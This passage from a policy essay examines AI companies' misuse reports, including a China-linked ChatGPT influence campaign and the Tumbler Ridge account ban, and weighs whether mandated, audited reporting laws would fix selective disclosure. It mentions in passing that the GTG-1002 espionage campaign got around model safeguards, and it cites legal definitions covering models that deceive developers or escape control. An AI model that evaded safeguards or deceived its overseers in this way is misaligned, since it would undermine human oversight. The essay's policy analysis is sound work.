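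Nimmo also cautioned reporters that the influence operation had not created the debate over data centers, which "existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

Independent researchers had found little foreign activity of this kind. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Dina Sadek of the social media analysis company Graphika said that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation." Graphika had followed the subject on several platforms for a year and knew of only two possible exceptions, a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American tech companies and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Darren Linvill, who helps lead a Clemson University center that studies online manipulation,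 had also looked for coordinated Chinese efforts. "We haven't found much," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026).

None of this contradicts OpenAI, since outsiders can easily miss a small campaign that almost nobody saw. The critics objected mainly that the report helped people who wanted to dismiss the opposition to data centers. Five days before the report, AI industry groups had blamed China for stirring up the opposition, as Axios reported in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). House Republicans had already written to the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns. On the day OpenAI published the report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate.

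Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report "a considerable boon" for Republicans who blamed foreigners for the backlash, and a convenient story for AI developers. It accepted that the operation was real but argued that this did not make people's concerns less legitimate. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) added that the campaign used "facts that happen to be true." OpenAI had not called those facts false, but it said the accounts were "claiming" that data centers raised prices, a word that suggests doubt even if they do.

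Real opponents of data centers had already come under this suspicion. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is developing a huge data center in Utah, claimed in May that foreign influence was fueling opposition to it. A woman whose firm was on O'Leary's list told NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* that "we are certainly not a Chinese cell." O'Leary was relying on a report by a cryptocurrency advocacy group, so OpenAI can't be blamed for that accusation. But OpenAI published its report while others were making much bigger claims about Chinese influence, and it must have known they would cite it.

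The commercial stakes were large. The Next Web noted that local opposition blocked or delayed American data center projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, by one count, and that OpenAI has argued that building data centers matters to the country's ability to compete with China.

There was also a respectable reason to publish the finding. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes the finding seriously, pointed out that in 2022 China ran covert accounts posing as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. OpenAI drew the same comparison, citing research by others. If China's government does this to industries it wants to dominate, an early and unsuccessful attempt is worth knowing about.

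Overall, OpenAI described the campaign fairly, and its interests are easier to see in its decision to feature it. A year earlier, it gave an Iranian operation with about as little reach six pages near the end of a long collection. The data center campaign was one of only two in its report, although OpenAI was starting to publish shorter reports anyway. OpenAI wrote in the title that Chinese operations "are targeting" American debates, and reported later in the text that they failed. It would be reassuring if OpenAI gave the same prominence to a covert campaign in favor of data centers.

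### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, the month it published the report that Bender criticized, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI did not tell the police about the account when it banned it, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting. It later changed the threshold and apologized.

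The failure concerned a police referral, which is quite different from a public report, though many people would see it as proof that the company was watching the wrong threats. A referral is private, names a person and goes to police who can visit that person. A misuse report usually comes out months later, often without names, and is meant for other companies, researchers and the public. An anonymous paragraph about the account in the October 2025 report would almost certainly not have saved anyone. Publishing the user's name would have seriously breached their privacy over a suspicion that OpenAI itself thought too weak to take to the police.

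So leaving the case out was reasonable. It is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding something embarrassing, because nobody yet knew how embarrassing the case would become.

The case does show that OpenAI was finding and banning at least one kind of user who is missing from the reports. None of the 24 cases is about an individual who might be planning violence, so readers would not have learned from them that OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police about such people, or what threshold it used. The company could have said how many accounts it banned over possible violence and how many it referred to the police, without identifying anyone. A general ban count like Anthropic's wouldn't help, because it would combine these accounts with all the others.

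A single case like Tumbler Ridge doesn't show how common such users are, or how many people with similar accounts never hurt anyone. The anger over it is also in tension with Bender's objection that OpenAI could watch its users and take on the work of a government, because people were angry that the company had seen something and kept it to itself. A lower threshold for calling the police might prevent some attacks, but OpenAI would also report more people who were never going to commit one.

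## Does the criticism support reporting that is required by law and audited?

Much of the criticism stems from OpenAI and Anthropic deciding for themselves what to publish. This seems to support a legal requirement, because companies that had to report every case of a certain kind could no longer choose the ones that suit them.

This argument is partly right, because a law could fix much of the selection problem and auditors could check many claims that readers now have to take on trust. But the laws that California, New York and the EU have passed mostly deal with severe incidents, and the reports they require go to officials. These laws would have made public almost none of the cases critics have argued about.

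### What a better law could fix

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is a complete count by category. If OpenAI had to say how many accounts it banned for fraud, for influence operations and for possible violence, readers could compare its published cases with those totals. A law could also require a random sample of closed cases, with the names removed, to show what typical misuse looks like. Companies would need common definitions, because one might count a network of 5,000 fake accounts as a single case and another as 5,000.

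Counts would not help with claims that outsiders cannot check. Those claims call for auditable reporting, which an independent party can check against the company's records. An auditor with access to the logs of GTG-1002's activity could try to reproduce Anthropic's figure of 80–90%, or might find that it was a rough guess. Attribution would be harder to audit, since some of the evidence may come from governments or other companies.

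Penalties for false statements would probably help the least. California already forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's claim of "thousands of requests per second," which it corrected within a day, would almost certainly be exempt, and it may not have concerned catastrophic risk. Most of the overstatement critics complained about was a matter of emphasis, which is hard to punish. The penalties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

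No law could remove a company's self-interest. OpenAI could still write at length about Chinese accounts that attacked data centers, but if it had to publish a full count with the report, readers could see how unusual such accounts were.

### What the laws require now

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human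 oversight." The law also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, if either causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public cannot get it through a records request. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary without names.

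New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends it, uses the same definitions as California but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. These reports are also exempt from public disclosure, but the state office that receives them may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could perhaps ask for more without passing another law.

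The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and it applies whether the AI led to the harm "directly or indirectly." *AI Act incident notification* argues that applying this duty to general-purpose models contradicts the act's own definition of a serious incident. But an explanatory clause, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to incidents caused by the "development or use of the model," which suggests that misuse counts.

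The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, sets out the details and explicitly includes cyberattacks. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is optional, but the European Commission can enforce the underlying law from August 2026.

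The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is closer to what the critics need. It requires online services to publish figures on their content moderation at least once a year, using standard templates and dividing the figures by type of violation. Anthropic's own ban count has no such breakdown. Anthropic said in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it had completed the templates for the parts of Claude.ai that the act covers, from May to December 2025, but warned that the format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai."

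The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, so OpenAI must comply with the act's strictest rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. These rules require services to publish their figures twice a year and pay for a yearly independent audit. How useful the figures and audits will be depends on how much of ChatGPT the Commission treats as a search engine.

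### Four cases under these rules

The table shows how the incident-reporting rules would apply to three cases from the earlier sections and to an ordinary romance scam, assuming that all the rules were in force and, for the EU column, that the harm happened in Europe. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

| Case | California and New York | EU AI Act and code | Would the public see a report? |
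|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage campaign | No report | Probably, to the AI Office within five days | No |
| Data center posts | No report | No report | No |
| Tumbler Ridge account | No report | None at the time of the ban, possibly one after the deaths | No |
| Ordinary romance scam | No report | Usually no report | At most as part of a DSA count |

GTG-1002 fails the American test on two counts. Nobody has suggested that it did $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic said that people approved the important steps, which sounds like meaningful oversight. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Claude's autonomy, but the test gives a company that wants to avoid filing a report an incentive to exaggerate the human role instead.

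In Europe, Anthropic would probably have had to report the campaign, because the attackers broke into several organizations. The final report would have covered the chain of events, the inputs the attackers used and how they got around the safeguards. That is close to what Jen Easterly asked Anthropic to publish. But the security researchers who doubted the story would not have received the report, because it would have gone to the AI Office.

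The data center posts would not count as a reportable incident under any of these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the laws, points out that the EU expects companies to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, but posts that almost nobody read are hardly a serious incident. Publishing the report that best supports the charge of self-interest would therefore still have been OpenAI's choice.

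When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, no one had been hurt, so there was no incident to report. California and New York have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, and the eight deaths in the shooting would fall below the threshold for one. In the EU, a single death is enough to require a report, but only if OpenAI had reason to suspect that ChatGPT contributed to it. Even then, the report would have come too late to help the victims. The DSA also requires hosting services to alert the police to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but it is unclear whether that covers private conversations with a chatbot.

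A romance scam could be reportable in the EU if the victim lost a house, but OpenAI rarely learns how much a victim lost. Because the incident laws apply to one incident at a time, thousands of small frauds may never trigger a report, even if together they do more damage than a single reportable attack. For such frauds, the DSA's tables would be more useful than any of the incident laws.

### What could an auditor check?

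*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information." Auditors would, for instance, get governance records and interview staff, and could visit the company's premises to inspect the most sensitive material. To audit a misuse report, they would mainly need the users' conversations, the investigators' notes and the list of cases the company decided not to publish.

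The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore catch errors and exaggeration, but a company determined to hide a batch of cases might well succeed.

There is already some evidence that outside review catches errors. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."

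METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but said the report did not adequately support it. Security researchers could reasonably have said the same of the espionage report. The review also seems to have had an effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. However, METR was reviewing a risk report rather than a misuse report, and a survey is much easier to check than an investigation of hackers.

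Some evidence, such as that in Anthropic's September 2026 biology cases, is better suited to a confidential audit than to publication. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists' research was legitimate or hostile, and naming their institutions could have ruined the careers of innocent people. An auditor could read the conversations, look up the institution and ask a biologist whether Anthropic had described the work fairly, then publish only the answer. The auditor might not be able to tell what the scientists intended either, but could at least confirm that the uncertainty was real.

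Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, starting in 2028. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to a section on safety frameworks and public statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit would not cover incident reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole act. On either reading, auditors would have no general duty to check voluntary misuse reports. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, although the earlier text forbids payment that depends on the result.

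### What audits and mandates can't fix

Detection bias would distort even a complete count, and a badly designed law could make that bias worse. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. The EU code partly deals with this by requiring companies to also monitor police and media reports, research papers and social media posts.

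Auditors could estimate how much misuse a company misses. They might open 100 test accounts, use them to imitate scammers and see how many the company bans. If it banned 60, its published total for that kind of scam would probably be well below the true number. The estimate would be rough, because real scammers adapt and may behave quite differently from auditors.

Openly downloadable models are a bigger gap in this reporting, because their developers have no usage logs to audit. Stricter rules for Claude and ChatGPT might push some attackers toward these models, which would lower reported misuse without reducing actual misuse.

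### Reasons to reject a mandate

Yann LeCun's charge about open-source models is an argument against a mandate. If the espionage report was a tool of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to hurt their competitors, new rules would reward the company for exaggerating, so a critic can consistently reject both the report and the regulation.

The history of these laws gives LeCun some support. CSIS found that tougher state proposals failed while modest ones resembling what companies already did became law. The evidence on audits is more mixed. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York dropped an audit requirement after negotiations with "heavy industry influence." This suggests that the industry did not want one. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobby against the Illinois law. They may have believed in audits, or known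 that they could afford them more easily than smaller rivals.

None of these laws bans open models, and many of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. LeCun's worry would be a stronger objection to a law requiring every developer to count all misuse, since developers of downloadable models couldn't comply. A sensible law would apply only to services whose operators can see how people use them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger should want an auditor to check its claims, whatever they think of other regulation.

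Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, has warned against a duty to report every suspicion to the police. Simple arithmetic supports her warning. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a company flags every such user but also wrongly flags one user in 1,000. The police would then receive about 100 innocent people's names for each real attacker. These numbers are invented, but planned attacks are certainly rare. This is a good argument against automatic referrals, but it has little force against publishing how many referrals a company makes, because the totals don't expose anyone.

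Required reporting also raises a broader concern about privacy. Emily Bender objected to how closely OpenAI watches its users, and a law that punished companies for missing misuse would encourage them to watch more closely. Auditors would also have to read some private conversations. Requiring companies only to count and describe the misuse they have already found involves no new monitoring, which is a strong reason to prefer it to requiring them to find all misuse.

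Finally, companies might disclose only what the law requires. Anthropic's voluntary report on GTG-1002 ran to 13 pages, while a California incident report needs only a few sentences and is never made public. China's broad duty to report misuse to the authorities hasn't guaranteed public information either, judging by the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. However, they might have published nothing even without that duty.

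So far the American laws don't seem to have discouraged voluntary reporting. California's reporting duties began in January 2026, and both companies have published detailed misuse reports since. But those duties barely overlap with the voluntary reports, so this is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a law that covered the same information. Such a law would be less likely to discourage publication if it required public counts and confidential audits but left companies free to publish their own case studies. Even then, lawyers might advise companies to say less, because any published claim could become evidence against them.
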